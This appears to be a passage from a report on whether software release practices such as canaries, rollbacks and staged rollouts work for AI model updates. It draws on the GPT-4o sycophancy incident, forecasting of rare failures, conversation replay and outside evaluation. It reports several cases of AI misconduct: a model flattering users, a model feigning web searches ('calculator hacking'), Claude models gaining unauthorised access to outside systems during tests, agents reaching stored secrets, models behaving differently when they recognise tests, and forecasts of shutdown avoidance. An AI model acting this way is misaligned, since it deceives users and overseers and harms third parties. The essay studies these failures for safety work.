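However, a lab learns less about the public from a trusted group. Suppose one user in 1,000 would try to misuse the model. A random group of 10,000 would include about ten such people, and the lab could study what they tried and whether the safeguards stopped them. If vetting reduces the share to one in 100,000, a trusted group of the same size has only about a 10% chance of including even one. The lab should then expect to see no misuse attempts during the trial, whether its safeguards are good or bad.

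Trusted users may also have more expertise than the public. A security engineer may quickly notice that a model has done something it shouldn't, so a small expert group could be more useful than a large random one for finding some technical faults. But that group would provide little evidence about how the model responds to a lonely teenager or someone who believes everything it tells them, and its members may use the model for a narrower range of tasks.

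A lab can fill some of these gaps by hiring people to attack the safeguards. OpenAI tests its most advanced models with automated attacks before public release and has outsiders test them too. Testers can show that a safeguard fails, but they can't easily show how often it will fail when millions of people use the model. To learn that, the lab needs users who resemble the public. The tests of the corrected 737 MAX included airline crews for a similar reason, since test pilots are more skilled than most pilots who would fly the aircraft. But those crews flew in a simulator, where a mistake couldn't hurt anyone.

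## Whether a model update can be a small change

Canary releases and rollback work best on small changes, meaning changes whose effects engineers can predict, test and remove without disturbing anything else. The number of lines edited matters much less. In AWS's example of two servers that signal to each other, an engineer changed a single number, and the old and new versions could no longer work together.

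### Changing anything changes everything

Software engineers keep changes small by dividing a program into parts that affect each other only in specified ways. Machine learning makes this hard. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) call the problem "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

Suppose a program learns to estimate house prices from floor area alone. It will put a lot of weight on area, partly because bigger houses tend to have more bathrooms. If engineers add the number of bathrooms as an input and retrain the program, some of that weight will move from area to bathrooms, although nobody edited the weight on area. If they later drop the bathroom count without retraining, the estimates will come out too low.

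Sculley and colleagues at Google apply the principle to training settings and the choice of data as well as inputs. Splitting the work among several models doesn't fully solve the problem. When a system combines their predictions, improving one model can make the combined result worse, because its remaining mistakes may now coincide with the other models' mistakes. A language model has the same problem on a larger scale, since the same weights help it answer questions about cooking, tax and computer code.

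When the online shop turns off the flag for its new delivery estimate, its machines go back to running the old code. A lab can't undo the effect of a reward signal this way. A reward signal is one of the scores used in post-training to rate a model's answers. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, and another whether users like it. Training combines the scores, so engineers can't afterward identify a group of weights that holds one signal's effect. To remove that effect, they have to retrain the model without the signal, or return to an earlier model and lose everything else they have trained since.

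Reward signals can also pass separate tests and fail together. Suppose a lab's main signal scores a frank answer 0.3 points higher than a flattering one. The lab tries two new signals, each of which favors the flattering answer by 0.2 points. The frank answer's lead is then

with either new signal: 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1

with both: 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1.

A model trained with either signal alone would still learn to be frank, but a model trained with both would learn to flatter.

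### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI believes something like this happened to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. In April 2025, an update made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company made such updates. It had released five major ones for GPT-4o in about a year. Engineers often tested many minor adjustments separately, combined them into one model and then tested that. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. The combined model then went through several kinds of test:

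| Test | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Set questions on math, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Good enough to continue |
| Spot checks | Conversations between the model and OpenAI's own experts | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings and usage by a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

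In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the same tests from the employees' side. OpenAI tried a handful of candidate models on users, who preferred one called HH and were more likely to come back to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to praise users and keep them talking. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI describes a vaguer warning, saying that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style.

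OpenAI had to choose between good scores and its testers' impressions. It launched the model because users had liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Users complained almost immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the trouble. On Monday they began returning users to an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

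The original prompt may have made things worse. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) reports that it told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. An OpenAI employee said at the time that the prompt had unintended effects and that the company had found an "antidote". OpenAI still decided to replace the weights, and its later account focuses on training.

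The rollback did not fully remove the sycophancy either, because OpenAI returned to GG, a late-March version that Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was also sycophantic. The company kept GG because it was better at math, science and coding than the version before it. If each change had been a separate feature with its own flag, OpenAI could have kept these improvements and turned off the sycophancy.

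### OpenAI's explanation and promises

OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal could reward flattery.

The New York Times gives a simpler explanation, that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. A good test of that signal alone could have caught the problem if the signal caused it, but might not have if the combination of changes did. OpenAI could tell these explanations apart by retraining the model with one change left out at a time, but neither account mentions such an experiment.

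Either way, testing the finished model for sycophancy might have stopped the launch. OpenAI's published rules for model behavior already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems but no sycophancy test in its release process. To this extent, the failure was an ordinary omission that a better checklist would have prevented.

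OpenAI promised to add that test and to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block a launch because of testers' impressions even when the A/B results looked good. This moves some of the burden of proof onto whoever wants to launch. The company also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to improve its offline and A/B tests. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effects to be fairly subtle. It concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and planned to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

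### Rewards that spread

A lab can test for sycophancy only if someone has thought of it. The lab also has to guess what else a reward might teach a model, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that few people would have thought to test for.

ChatGPT's users could choose among several personalities, including a playful one called Nerdy. OpenAI trained its models with a reward for that style. In 76.2% of the datasets the company later examined, the reward tended to be higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than for other answers to the same problem. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

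OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt. But as goblins appeared more often in answers with that prompt during training, they also appeared more often without it, by nearly the same proportion. The company thinks later training contributed to the spread, because engineers reused some of the model's own answers as training examples.

Removing the goblins was also slow. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025. It retired the Nerdy personality the following March, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but it had already started training its next model, GPT-5.5. Employees noticed that GPT-5.5 often mentioned goblins too, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's system prompt.

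Some habits that spread this way are harmful, unlike the goblins. Researchers have found that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They call this emergent misalignment, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that its cause is still in dispute. An experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, cited in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), found that even training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic.

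*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open-source models. It appeared late in training, after a model had nearly finished learning the task, so engineers could often avoid it by stopping earlier. Larger models were more susceptible, though, so the result is less encouraging for frontier models, which are very large.

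### Ordinary bugs that look like a worse model

Worse answers don't always come from new weights. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had become worse or inconsistent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes the company's postmortem, which traced the complaints to three bugs in the software that runs the models:

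- A routing error affected 16% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the text that three models produced.
- A compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip, had a fault that affected the choice of each next piece of text. This lasted almost two weeks for one model, Claude Haiku 3.5.

*Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident notice, reports that a bug began affecting Sonnet 4 on 5 August and got worse from 29 August. Anthropic opened an investigation in early September, about four weeks after the bug began, and fixed the bug on 4 September. By 12 September, the company had identified the causes of all the reported problems.

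A website that failed 16% of requests would set off alarms within minutes, but Claude's servers were still returning text, some of it worse than usual. The bugs had different symptoms on different kinds of chips, so users' reports did not point to one cause. Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests of answer quality in more places, which suggests that its existing tests were too coarse and missed some of the affected servers.

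A bug that spoils a few answers is hard to see in an average score. If a model normally gets 80% of test questions right and a bug ruins one answer in 100, the expected score falls to 79.2%. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone can easily move the score by more than that 0.8-point drop.

Conventional software tests might also have helped. The programmer Mike Hearn, whom InfoQ quotes, was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests and noted that Anthropic's test for the compiler bug only printed results for someone to read. Once engineers found the faults, they could fix them without retraining, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-4o.

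Anthropic had similar trouble in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its coding tool. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made the model seem less intelligent to users. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. Software meant to clear old reasoning once, after a long break, kept clearing it for the rest of the session. Anthropic also added an instruction to the system prompt to keep text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100.

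Anthropic had tested the prompt line for several weeks without seeing a problem. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop in performance, so they deleted the line, four days after releasing it. The line had lowered performance in combination with other changes to the prompt, so prompt changes can interact much as reward signals do. But deleting a line takes minutes, and the company could measure the effect of each line without training another model. It has since promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's prompt, and to gradually release any change that might make the model less capable.

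### Whether smaller updates still help

Supporters of frequent releases can reply that all of this is a reason to make model updates smaller. If a lab changes one reward signal at a time, it has fewer possible causes to check when something goes wrong and loses less when it rolls back.

Some evidence suggests that updates within a model generation cause fewer regressions than moves to a new generation. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models judge how relevant documents were to a search. They counted a regression whenever an older version matched the human judgment and a newer one didn't. The regression rate was 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, but 28.0% between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini. The study covered one type of task, and the two figures come from different companies' models. With different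 instructions, the GPT figure was 11.5%.

Small losses can also add up. A dozen updates that each broke 2.3% of judgments could together break nearly as many as the large jump, if each broke different ones and none were repaired. The lab would have a dozen chances to notice a problem, but each loss would be harder to detect.

An update can raise a model's average accuracy while making it fail some questions it used to get right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates that raised average accuracy by between 4 and 20 percentage points. On one coding test, each updated model failed between 10 and 17 problems that the older model had solved. When asked to name the loudest animal on Earth, the older model correctly answered "blue whale", but the newer one answered "howler monkey". No single measure, such as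 the new model's confidence in its answer, reliably predicted which correct answers would become wrong.

Changing one thing at a time also takes more computing and testing for a model than for a website. To find out what each of ten training changes contributes to an update, a lab could train one model with all ten and ten more that each leave out a different one, for 11 training runs in total. Each release also needs time from expert testers, who gave the best warning about GPT-4o. If a lab releases five times as often with the same number of testers, they have a fifth as much time for each model.

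Labs also need a way to tell whether an update is small. OpenAI updated GPT-4o fairly often and expected the April changes to be subtle, and neither fact made them so. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring how often two versions handle the same request differently:

D = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)],

where *x* is a request and *g*ₜ(*x*) is what version *t* does with it, such as answering, declining or passing it to a person. If the new version declines 30 out of 1,000 requests that the old one answered, and handles the rest the same way, D is 3%. This is useful for spotting a change in refusals, but an honest answer and a flattering one both count as answering. The GPT-4o update could have scored close to zero, so a lab would have to compare what the answers say as well.

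Smaller updates are probably still better than rare large ones, mainly because they make faults easier to trace. But they need just as much testing, because a lab can only learn how small an update was by testing the finished model.

### What a lab can change separately

An AI product also has parts outside the weights, and a lab can change some of these much as a software company would.

| Part | Can engineers predict the effect? | Can they remove it alone? |
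|---|---|---|
| Tool permissions | Mostly, because ordinary software blocks the action | Yes |
| Filters on requests and answers | Partly, because the effect depends on what users and the model write | Yes |
| System prompt | Poorly, so they have to test it with each model | Yes |
| Reward signals and training data | Poorly | No, they have to retrain or return to earlier weights |

Tool permissions come closest to an ordinary feature flag. If the software around a model disables its email tool, the model can't send email through that tool, however it was trained. It may look for another way to send the message, so engineers have to check the other tools too. Sculley and colleagues recommend limiting how many times a system can take an action before it alerts a person. A lab could apply this by capping how many files a coding agent can delete in an hour.

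A lab can't safely change a model without rechecking its filters, even though it can change a filter alone. Engineers set the score at which a filter blocks an answer based on what the current model writes, and a new model may write differently. Prompts need rechecking for the same reason. Anthropic adjusts Claude Code for each new model, and when *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared several Claude models on the same coding prompts, one of them wrote JavaScript instead of Python.

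*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) therefore recommends keeping a fixed set of tests and running all of them whenever the model, the prompts or the main collection of documents changes. For the same reason, a lab that rolls back a model should also restore the prompt and filter settings that it tested with that model.

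## Failures that a staged rollout does not show

A lab that can't predict what a model update will change could still release it to a few users and watch for trouble. This works for an observable failure, which meets four conditions:

- It happens during the canary release.
- It changes a measurement that the team is watching.
- Engineers can trace it to the new version.
- Somebody notices it before it does serious harm.

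In a canary release, Doctor FootCare's coupon box would probably have met all four conditions within a day or two. A model's failure may not, and missing just one condition can let the release go ahead.

### Faults too rare for the trial

Suppose a new model does something dangerous in one of every 10 million conversations, and the lab's canary handles a million conversations a day. By the same formula as for a web service, the chance of at least one case in a day is

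1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)¹·⁰⁰⁰·⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%.

Suppose a failure occurs about once in 10 million conversations, and a lab's staged rollout covers one million conversations a day. The lab would need about 30 million conversations, or 30 days, for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If it then released the model to everyone and had 100 million conversations a day, it should expect about ten cases daily.

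Labs that release a new model every few weeks are unlikely to wait that long. Even 30 days without a case would not rule out a slightly rarer fault. A fault that occurred in one of every 20 million conversations would have a 22% chance of not appearing in the trial, and would cause about five cases a day after full release. That rate might be acceptable if the model gave people a bad recipe, but not if it gave them working instructions for a weapon.

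Somebody also has to recognize a rare failure when it occurs. Suppose an automated monitor catches every dangerous conversation but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000. In ten days, it would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations and, on average, one dangerous conversation.

### Harm that takes longer than the trial

Some harm builds up over weeks. Suppose a new model is warmer than the old one, and a lonely user starts talking to it every evening. Each conversation looks kind and harmless, but after six weeks the user has stopped calling friends and feels unable to cope without the chatbot. A two-day canary would end long before then. If the team was measuring how often people came back, the early signs of dependence would look like success.

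A lab could look for this by following the same volunteers for several months and asking about their lives away from the chatbot. The results would be useful, but they would probably come too late to inform the decision about whether to release that model.

Failures in agents can also appear late because their tasks can outlast the canary. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), warns that a minor error early in a task can lead to serious actions later, and that people increasingly supervise agents only occasionally. For example, an agent moving a company's customer records might misread a date format on its first day. The move finishes four days later, and the company discovers the mistake when it sends out the wrong bills at the end of the month. During a one-day canary, the agent would have seemed to work normally.

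A short canary also biases the sample of finished work toward short tasks. If half of an agent's tasks take an hour and half take a week, only the hour-long ones will finish in a two-day trial. The team would then be judging the model on what may be its easiest work.

### Failures that look like success

Arnold, Boston and colleagues at IBM pointed out in *Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle* (2020) that canaries and A/B tests need a meaningful measure of quality, which developers often don't have for a model. They proposed using both predictions of the model's accuracy and business figures such as sales, clicks and customer satisfaction.

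Business figures are a sensible way to judge a model that recommends products in a shop. For a chatbot, user satisfaction can rise when the answers get worse, as OpenAI found when users in its A/B test liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. Confident mistakes can also raise satisfaction. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together usually can't check the answer, so they may rate a clear but wrong answer above a careful "I'm not sure".

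OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes "calculator hacking", a failure that ordinary measurements would probably miss. The model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The behavior appeared with GPT-5.1. With GPT-5.4, it occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 conversations, so a canary release with a million conversations would have contained about 350 examples. But the service returns an answer as usual, and the arithmetic may even be right. To count these cases, a lab has to know what to look for or have something that searches for unfamiliar behavior.

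### Tracing a failure to the new model

Even when a measurement gets worse, the new model may not be the cause. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT and found that the rates often varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. OpenAI had changed system prompts and other settings during these periods, and people's use of a chatbot also varies with the season and the news.

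A canary release handles this problem fairly well, because the lab can compare the old and new models on the same days with randomly chosen users. The lab loses that comparison once everyone has the new model. A control group is also little help with a very rare fault, since one case with the new model and none with the old could easily be due to chance. Engineers can learn more by running the same conversation many times on both models.

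### Harm to people outside the product

A canary release mostly measures what happens to the developer's own users. If someone uses a chatbot to write convincing threats, the person who receives them can't report them through the chatbot's feedback button. If an agent breaks into another company's server to finish a task, its user may see only that the task succeeded. The other company sees the intrusion but may not know which model was responsible.

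Developers could try to list such harms in advance and watch for them. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, and that most organizations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic learned of one case of third-party harm about seven months after it happened.

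Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models had written and done. That search missed some transcripts from models with internet access. The company found these in August while gathering records to share with METR, and discovered in them a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

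These incidents happened in testing, not in a staged rollout. If anything, that should have made them easier to find, because Anthropic had the transcripts and could search them all.

The late discovery also shows that weeks without a known incident are reassuring only to the extent that somebody would have noticed one. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. At the time, Anthropic had not yet found the January incident, which an early version of the same model had caused. One break-in during a test is much less serious than a catastrophe, so METR's conclusion may still have been right.

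### Forecasting rare failures

Labs can estimate some rare risks without waiting for a failure. An ordinary test puts each question to a model once and records whether the answer was dangerous. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead estimates the probability that each question will produce a dangerous answer, either by asking it many times or by calculating how likely the model is to write particular words. A model that refused a question once may still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering it.

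A larger set of questions will usually contain a more effective one, and the researchers found that the increase often follows a regular pattern. If *p* is the probability of a dangerous answer to the most effective of *n* questions, then roughly

−log *p* = *C* × *n*⁻ᵈ,

where *C* and *d* are constants. The researchers estimate them from the ten riskiest questions in a small test. Each time *n* grows tenfold, −log *p* shrinks by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is two-thirds:

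| Number of questions | −log₁₀ *p* | Chance that the riskiest question gets a dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.89 | 13% |

A lab could measure the first two rows and forecast the others.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across their tests of the riskiest question, the method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they give a developer false confidence.

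The researchers also forecast whether some system prompts would lead a model to make harmful choices, such as avoiding being shut down. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points when the small test had not yet produced a harmful choice, which is when a lab most needs a forecast. The questions were also multiple-choice, and a model may act differently on a real task.

This method addresses much of the problem of rarity, at least for behavior the lab already knows how to recognize. It would not reveal an unfamiliar habit like calculator hacking. The researchers also tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many questions as they started with. A lab that tested 1,000 questions and then had 100 million conversations a day would have to extrapolate 100,000-fold for the first day alone.

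The forecasts also assume that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers. Attackers change their questions when the old ones fail, and other users find new uses for a more capable model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports some success in forecasting risk on questions left out of the test. But its 7,725 questions were paraphrases of only 309 originals, and the group left out was little more than twice as large as the group tested. Neither study shows how accurate a forecast would be for a new kind of attack.

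### Replaying real conversations

A lab can also find out how a new model would have answered last month's users. The method that Williams and colleagues studied at OpenAI resembles traffic teeing, in which a website sends copies of requests to a new version without showing anyone its answers. It has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
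2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Use other AI models to look for new kinds of misbehavior and count the known kinds.
4. After release, count the same things in real conversations to see whether the forecast was right.

The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When the rate of a kind of misbehavior changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, covers only some of these kinds of misbehavior. On the ones it covers, replay was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%.

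Replay was less impressive at predicting exact rates for GPT-5.4. Overall, it did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many did stay the same. It was closer than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories. Forecasts are most useful when rates change, and replay was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by at least half.

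The largest error was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted, at 35.2 cases per 100,000 conversations instead of 1.7. Most of the error came from differences between the replay system and the live service. The researchers suspect a difference in the software that generated the answers, which they have since fixed. An error of this size could still lead a lab to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

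Replay may help find failures that nobody has thought to measure. The automated search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, though the researchers established this only afterward. Finding one fairly common habit is also limited evidence that the search works in general. Its detection threshold was about three cases per 100,000 conversations. With 100 million conversations a day, a new kind of misbehavior just below that threshold could occur almost 3,000 times daily.

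Models can behave differently when they recognize a test, and replay reduces this problem too. When the researchers asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to that for real ones.

Agents are harder to replay because their work depends on files, websites and other programs. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the lab is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate those systems' responses. They tested this on records of about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. When the simulating model had access to the original record, a copy of the code and other aids, a judge model mistook its version for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without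 those aids, the figure was 11.6%.

Unlike a canary, replay never sends the bad answers to users, and the lab doesn't have to wait for new conversations. But it needs just as many conversations to find a rare fault. A million replayed conversations have a 10% chance of revealing a one-in-10-million fault, the same as a day of the canary in the earlier example. The researchers suggest replaying a larger share of the risky conversations and then correcting the estimate to account for this, which could help if the lab knows what a risky conversation looks like.

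This method largely can't detect slow harm, because it generates only the new model's next answer in a stored conversation. The user in that conversation was responding to the old model, so the record can't show how that person would have changed after six weeks with the new one. It also doesn't show what happened to anyone outside the conversation.

### What outside evaluators can add

Outside evaluators may look for failures the developer didn't consider, and they have less reason to hope a test goes well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise 43 times. In nine runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model lacked the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's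 general releases, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary users would see this behavior.

Forty-three runs were enough to find a fault that occurred in a fifth of them. If all 43 had gone well, the evaluators could have ruled out only faults that occur in more than about 7% of runs, with 95% confidence. The same statistical limit applies to the developer, but outside evaluators usually have less data.

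Outsiders can get more data by replaying public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. Their estimates of how often problems occur were off by an average factor of about 2.4, compared with 1.8 when they used OpenAI's own recent data. This is accurate enough for an outsider to learn roughly which problems are common, though the researchers did not test whether the method works for agents.

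Evaluators inside a company can examine better evidence, but they may not be able to publish it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers can check only part of its reasoning.

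METR had more direct doubts about Anthropic's ability to detect dangerous behavior. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argued that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. The limitations it listed included the possibility that models recognized tests more often than Anthropic believed, and that some misbehavior appeared only in particular situations and was harder to find than expected.

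Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

A reassuring result is weak evidence if the same methods would probably have produced it even if the risk were high. Suppose tests find nothing 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds that the risk is low by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2.

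The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR judged the company's argument without running its own tests. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication process.

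## Harm that a rollback does not undo

Finding a failure helps only if someone can still do something about it. Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to answer patients' emails, and a new version of the model mishandles private information. The lab can return the clinic to the old version the same day, and the clinic can restore overwritten records from a backup. But if the agent has sent one patient's test results to another, neither step will undo the disclosure.

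### When one event is enough

A canary release that receives a twentieth of the traffic causes about a twentieth of the failed requests that a full release would. Google notes in a footnote that this calculation covers only availability and excludes incidents such as data leaks.

With some kinds of harm, the first event does most of the damage. Once somebody has posted working instructions for a weapon online, a second copy changes little. If each use of a model has an independent chance *q* of causing such an event, the formula for detecting a rare fault also gives the chance of harm:

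chance of at least one event in *n* uses = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

In this table, *q* is 1 in 10,000 and the full service handles a million uses a day.

| Uses of the new model | Expected events | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 50,000 (a day's canary with 5% of traffic) | 5 | 99.3% |
| 1,000,000 (a day of full release) | 100 | Almost 100% |

The canary avoids 95 of the 100 expected events, which is a large benefit if they are failed purchases. If a single event would be a disaster, the canary lowers the chance of disaster by less than one percentage point. To get that chance below 1% with 50,000 uses, *q* would have to be under about 1 in 5 million.

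A trial of 100 uses here has about a 1% chance of causing harm and is no more likely to reveal the problem, because the team finds out only when the harm happens. The trial would reveal more if the team could also detect dangerous attempts that fail. Suppose the model tries something dangerous in one of every 100 uses, and a safeguard stops 99 of every 100 attempts. In 100 uses, the team then has a 63% chance of seeing an attempt, while the chance of harm is still only 1%.

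Many irreversible harms are less extreme than this. Nobody can take back a leaked address book, but leaking five is better than leaking 100, so a canary still helps. *q* is the chance of the harm itself. Most people who get a dangerous answer from a chatbot will never act on it, so a model could give such answers much more often than it causes a disaster.

If one event is enough to cause harm that a rollback can't undo, a lab has to make *q* very small before anyone uses the model, which usually takes several safeguards. Four safeguards that each miss a tenth of dangerous events would together miss 1 in 10,000 if they failed independently. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which safeguards did not fail independently. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. The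 accident defeated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of the bombs, and the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented the explosion.

### What remains after the old model returns

An agent can pay an invoice, delete a file or send an email, and restoring an earlier model does not undo any of these actions. Nor does it make an exposed password secret again. In one 2026 incident, agents accessed hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

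Developers can design some actions to be reversible. The software around an agent might hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, or move deleted files to a folder instead of erasing them. This slows the agent down a little and helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time.

Information is hard to take back once a model has given it out. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) considers a user who gets a model to help design a dangerous pathogen. The company can close the user's account, but that is too late if the user has already circulated the design. Restricting the model is still worthwhile because it may stop someone else from getting the same help.

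A withdrawn model's answers may also become training data for other models. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports growing concern that foreign competitors train cheaper models on the output of American ones. Direct attempts to do this may be simple enough to stop, but it is harder to prevent competitors from buying users' conversations from third parties.

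Removing the bad answers before training on the rest doesn't always work. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the lists never mentioned owls. Harmful tendencies could spread this way too, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations.

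The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different weights. The main danger is therefore to a lab's own later models, which often share a starting point with the withdrawn model. A lab that records which model wrote each training example can at least find the affected data and retrain without it.

### Restricting a model that people depend on

Before shutting a model down, a lab can try narrower measures. O'Brien and colleagues call all of these deployment corrections and sort them into five groups:

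| What the lab restricts | Examples |
|---|---|
| Users | Block an account, or keep access only for approved customers |
| Frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour |
| Abilities | Filter out malware, or stop the model from setting itself new goals |
| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or turn off web browsing |
| The whole model | Withdraw it, cut the power or destroy it |

A lab can combine a rollback with restricted access. If somebody used a model to design a pathogen, for example, the lab might keep the model available to a few customers whose work is critical to safety and return everyone else to the previous generation.

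O'Brien and colleagues advise labs to prepare for emergencies by listing the threats they expect, deciding what evidence would trigger each response, and writing down who can act. Software should act by itself where people would be too slow. For example, a filter has to stop a pathogen design before the user receives it. Other decisions need human judgment, and a lab could spread the authority to make them, as Toyota did by letting any production-line worker stop the line. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a model starts hijacking requests while the chief executive is asleep. The security team's leader consults the response plan and shuts the model down without waiting for approval.

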